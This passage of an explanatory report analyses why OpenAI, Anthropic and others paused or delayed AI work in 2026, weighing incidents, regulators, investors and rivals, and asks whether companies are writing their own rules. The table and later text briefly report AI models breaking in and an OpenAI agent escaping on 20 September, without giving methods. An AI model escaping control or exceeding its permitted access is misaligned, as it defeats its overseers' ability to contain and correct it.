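|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face incident | Strong |
| Anthropic's August halt to some tests and training | Break-ins by its own models | Fair |
| OpenAI's September pause | Further incidents with its agents | Strong |
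| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own safety tests | Fair |
| OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic had promised first | Fair |
| Signatures on the White House Accord | A request from the American president | Fair |
| Signatures on the Paris Call | A request from governments, at little immediate cost | Fair |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Unclear | Weak |

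Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case because the company says no incident prompted it. Staff may have influenced it, though no public account shows that they demanded the delay. NDTV reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. Other employees who shared his fears might have stayed because the company was prepared to slow down.

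Expected law is another possible explanation. The EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions earlier that month, and a new safety measure would give either company a better answer to them. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating both companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This pressure is compatible with Amodei's explanation, since a company can act before the next incident partly because it expects a regulator to ask about it.

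Investors could have pushed OpenAI toward pausing or against it. In August, The Business Times described the company as preparing for a public offering of its shares, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). A company about to go public wants to avoid another break-in, but it also wants new products to sell. No public evidence connects the offering to OpenAI's pauses, so it is only a plausible background reason for them.

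Rivals also affect how much a delay sets a company back. Business Standard reports that METR found Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company moving that quickly may feel able to spare six weeks. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start training in November.

There is little evidence that an international body caused OpenAI's wide pause. OpenAI announced it within two days of the Security Council session and four days after the UN Panel's brief on agents, so the timing is consistent with such influence. But OpenAI attributed the decision to its own agent's escape on 20 September, which is a simpler explanation. The Paris Call obtained promises from companies, but the reports on it give no example of a company changing a practice as a result.

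If anything, it was often the companies that persuaded the governments. The Paris Call included much of what Altman had asked the Security Council for seven weeks earlier, including common standards and better incident reporting. Many researchers had wanted the same things for years, so he was not solely responsible. Still, no government in Paris got OpenAI to accept a limit that the company had not already suggested.

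### Are the companies writing their own rules?

That overlap supports a common suspicion that the appeals favor the leading companies. These companies know more about advanced models than any government does, so officials will tend to start from the companies' drafts. The Paris signatories agreed to build on "existing frameworks", and companies wrote many of those. Strict standards can also protect a company that is already ahead. OpenAI can afford a large team to run safety tests, while a new competitor with 50 employees may have to spend much of its money on them.

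A sceptic might add that the companies are releasing new models now while asking mainly for rules that would apply to everybody later. Thresholds on superintelligence would not affect any product on sale today, and even Anthropic set the end date of its own delay.

The companies have some good replies. Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei had argued in June that voluntary commitments were no longer enough for some risks, and called for mandatory tests and government powers to restrict dangerous releases. A company that only wanted to write its own rules would be unlikely to ask for an authority that could block its products. OpenAI's September pause was also a real sacrifice, unless the company was exaggerating.

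A selfish motive would not make the rules bad. DuPont expected to profit from the ozone treaty, and the treaty still worked. It matters more who decides what the standards contain. If OpenAI proposed a threshold and an independent body could lower it, the company's motive would matter much less than if OpenAI also ran the test and judged the result.

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example shows that a company can delay a product without an international agreement, but not that every company will. Amodei's answer is that one careless developer can create risks for everyone.

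Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist a slowdown, because it sells chips to competing AI companies and would probably sell fewer if they all trained less. It signed the White House Accord, which calls for company controls and audits rather than a slower pace. Nvidia was not a signatory in Paris, but Hugging Face was, two months after Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face.
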